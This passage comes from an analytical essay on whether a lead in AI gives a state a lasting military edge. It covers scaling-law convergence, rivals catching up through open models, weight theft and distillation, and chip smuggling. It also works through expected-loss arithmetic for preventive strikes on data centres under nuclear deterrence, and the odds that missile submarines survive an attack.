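Each tenfold increase in computing removes about 30% of the loss that remains above 1.7. The big spender therefore has less and less left to gain, while the small spender can still make easy improvements. With the paper's figures, the gap in loss between their models grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years the big spender is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap is less than half its maximum.

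The real data are mixed. Models costing 50 cents to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared open models by size, the gap seemed constant or growing.

They also name exceptions that cover much of what matters in war. Their formula describes models that learn to imitate human text, but newer models also learn from whether their attempts succeed. A leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct steps in a row, such as taking over a network. And in a contest, as in a race, a small difference in ability can decide who wins. The leader may therefore have a decisive advantage in attack even as scores on a test of general knowledge converge.

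Rivals have faster ways to catch up than training their own models from scratch. They can download open models, which were recently four to five months behind the best closed ones on hacking tests. They could also steal a closed model's weights. The weights of Kimi K2.6, for example, take up about 500 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can transmit in little more than an hour. Anthropic says Chinese developers have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and train their own models on it.

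All these methods improve the quality of the rival's copies without giving it more chips to run them on. Chinese companies have turned to smuggling and foreign data centres to get more chips. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. A government at war could easily lose access to rented computers abroad. America is therefore more likely to keep a lasting lead by running more copies than by having much better ones.

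The American monopoly on nuclear weapons shows how hard it can be to use even a long lead. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American design its spies had obtained. The monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin. American leaders had few bombs at first and little wish to use them against cities again. AI copies might be easier to exploit, because their owner could use them to spy, disrupt networks or improve existing weapons without killing people on that scale.

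A lead in AI also has to last longer than the work it is used for. Codebreaking and hacking can produce results within weeks. But in the earlier missile example, building and testing still took seven years even when design was instant, so a two-year lead would end long before the first missile left the factory.

### Why the weaker side might strike first

Pruet and colleagues point out that a trailing state that expects an abrupt jump has more reason to strike first, whether or not the jump comes. The copying argument adds to the pressure because it implies that the state would have very little time to respond in any other way.

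Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would not let a rival gain dominance through AI and would sabotage its projects first, by hacking if possible and by attacking data centres if necessary. Their argument implies that a lead would be hard to keep as well as dangerous. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* traces the danger to the leader's inability to promise credibly that it would never use its advantage to dominate others. If it could, rivals might prefer a share of the benefits to the risk of war.

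A weaker state may be tempted to attack its rival's data centres, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the state would lose 100 points if its rival gained a decisive lead. It would lose 20 points by attacking, and the attack would prevent the lead half the time. On these narrow terms, an attack looks worthwhile to the state if it puts the chance of a decisive lead above 40%, even if that estimate is wrong.

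If the attack also carries a 5% risk of a nuclear war that would mean a loss of 1,000 points, its expected loss rises from 20 points to 70. The attack can prevent a loss of at most 50 points, so it is never worthwhile. A state whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack also has less to fear from its rival's AI, because it can still threaten to retaliate against an invasion.

Deterrence restrains the state least when it expects AI to make its own nuclear weapons vulnerable. It would then be defenceless, and might lose 500 points instead of 100. The same attack becomes worthwhile, despite the risk of nuclear war, once the state puts the chance of such a lead above 28%.

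The leader can face similar pressure. If it expects its rival to catch up in six months, it has a reason to use its advantage before then. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AI as well as to deny them to others.

Copies are hard to destroy in a preventive attack. Their owner can spread them across many data centres and store the weights in secret locations. Destroying a tenth of the chips removes only about a tenth of the copies. An enemy would do better to strike before the model exists, when training may depend on a few very large sites. The temptation to attack is therefore likely to be strongest at that stage, when there is the least evidence that a jump is coming.

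Scholars disagree about whether an advantage for attackers always makes states less safe. In a paper cited by Garfinkel and Dafoe, the political scientist James Fearon argued that easier attack can deter cautious leaders by making the outcome of a war more uncertain. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they must pay for large forces to keep the peace and the wars that still happen are big. If that is right, an AI lead that makes attack somewhat easier could do more harm than one that makes it very easy.

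An attacker needs near-perfect success to escape nuclear retaliation. Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea, and AI gives its enemy a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the eight attempts are independent, the chance that at least one submarine survives is 57%. At 99% per submarine, that chance is still 8%, and one submarine can destroy many cities. But a single breakthrough in sensing could expose all eight together. A country with only one submarine at sea, the usual minimum for Britain and France, is also much more vulnerable. A government that fears such a breakthrough can add mobile missiles on land or build more submarines. It could also prepare to launch its missiles on the first warning of an attack, which is cheaper and faster but makes a false alarm far more dangerous.
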